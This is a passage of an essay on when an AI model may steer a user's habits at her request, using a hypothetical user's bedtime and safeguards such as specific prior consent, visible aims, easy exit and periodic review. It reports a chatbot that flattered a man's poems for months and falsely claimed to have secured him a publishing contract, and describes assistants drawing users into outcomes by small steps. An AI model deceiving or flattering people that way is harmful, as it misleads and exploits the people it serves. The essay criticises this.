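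Nobody can end this regress by finding a preference that nothing has influenced, but some influences are more suspicious than others. The video company profits when Ruth keeps watching, so it probably didn't build its feed to make her want to stop. The feed could still have had that effect by accident, if clips about giving up phones held her attention.

More importantly, the *assistant* hadn't yet influenced Ruth's bedtime when she made the request, so the request can't be a product of its steering, whatever else shaped it. That timing doesn't protect her if the assistant's company first made her anxious about sleep to sell her the feature. It also protects her less each time she renews the arrangement, because the assistant has influenced her for more months by then.

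So the regress is less of a problem for prior consent than for consent given during or after the steering, though it is still a problem. Prior consent also has to be specific, because the more freedom a request gives the assistant, the more of Ruth's later wants it can shape in her name.

### Choices that only look like choices

Someone who agrees to every step may still not have chosen the outcome. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that AI can preserve the appearance of meaningful choice while weakening people's ability to choose. Ji draws on the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between *opting*, in which someone faces a transformative decision as her own, and *drifting*, in which she reaches the same outcome by small steps without seeing that she is committing herself.

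One of Ji's examples is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems. A chatbot praised them for months and eventually claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan. He went to the meeting it had described, but nobody came. This was deception, which is wrong for more familiar reasons. A student who asks an AI for career advice might have a subtler problem. Suppose it ranks five realistic careers, and she picks the first without wondering what the list left out or whether those were the right things to want. She may have done little of the choosing, even though nobody lied to her.

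Ji thinks the danger is greatest for people with little room for mistakes and few other advisers, who may have only an AI's suggestion to guide them. The argument is philosophical and doesn't measure how often this happens. People also drifted into careers long before AI, on the advice of parents and teachers. But Ji has identified a real gap in consent. Ruth might agree to a dimmer screen in January, to fewer notifications in March and to having late invitations declined in May. By autumn, the assistant would be running her evenings without her ever having decided that it should.

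### Safeguards for steering on request

A *prior request* answers the objection that steering is disrespectful, because Ruth decides for herself that she needs help. It also answers much of the knowledge objection, because she supplies the goal. The request should name both the goal and the methods, so that permission to dim the screen isn't taken as permission to decline invitations. An assistant may ask whether she wants help, since many people never find the tools their phones already have. Allcott and colleagues suggest regular prompts for this reason. They also mention default limits that people can turn off, but a default isn't a request, because it would also steer people who never answered.

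A *visible aim* addresses the autonomy objection. At eleven, the phone could display a message that the screen is dimming because Ruth wants to be asleep by half past. She can then take the influence into account and decide whether she still agrees with it. Visibility isn't enough unless she also asked for the influence, since people can manipulate one another openly.

To meet the objection from power, the arrangement needs an *easy exit*. Ruth should be able to end it in one step and keep her calendar and messages, so that the company can't use her dependence on them to keep steering her. A limit that she can cancel instantly at eleven at night does little to help her, but people may abandon a tool that allows no exceptions. Some participants in the phone experiment could extend a limit only after waiting two, five or twenty minutes. The idea is that a passing temptation may fade during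 the wait, but a real need won't. Ruth's assistant could make her wait two minutes for another clip at night but let her cancel the whole arrangement immediately during the day.

*Periodic review* is meant to address drift and the regress. Every three months, the assistant could show Ruth her January request in her own words, with a list of everything it has changed since. Ji similarly recommends lasting records of the assumptions behind an AI's recommendations, and chances to revisit decisions. The steering should stop unless Ruth renews it, because otherwise her silence would count as approval.

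Pausing the steering before Ruth answers would also help, though a short pause wouldn't remove its influence completely. In the phone experiment, about a fifth of the payments' effect remained four to six weeks after they ended. Ruth might therefore still prefer early nights after two weeks without the assistant, partly because of its earlier steering. But if she says after the pause that she wants her late nights back, the assistant should leave her screen alone, even if her sleep record suggests that she will regret it.
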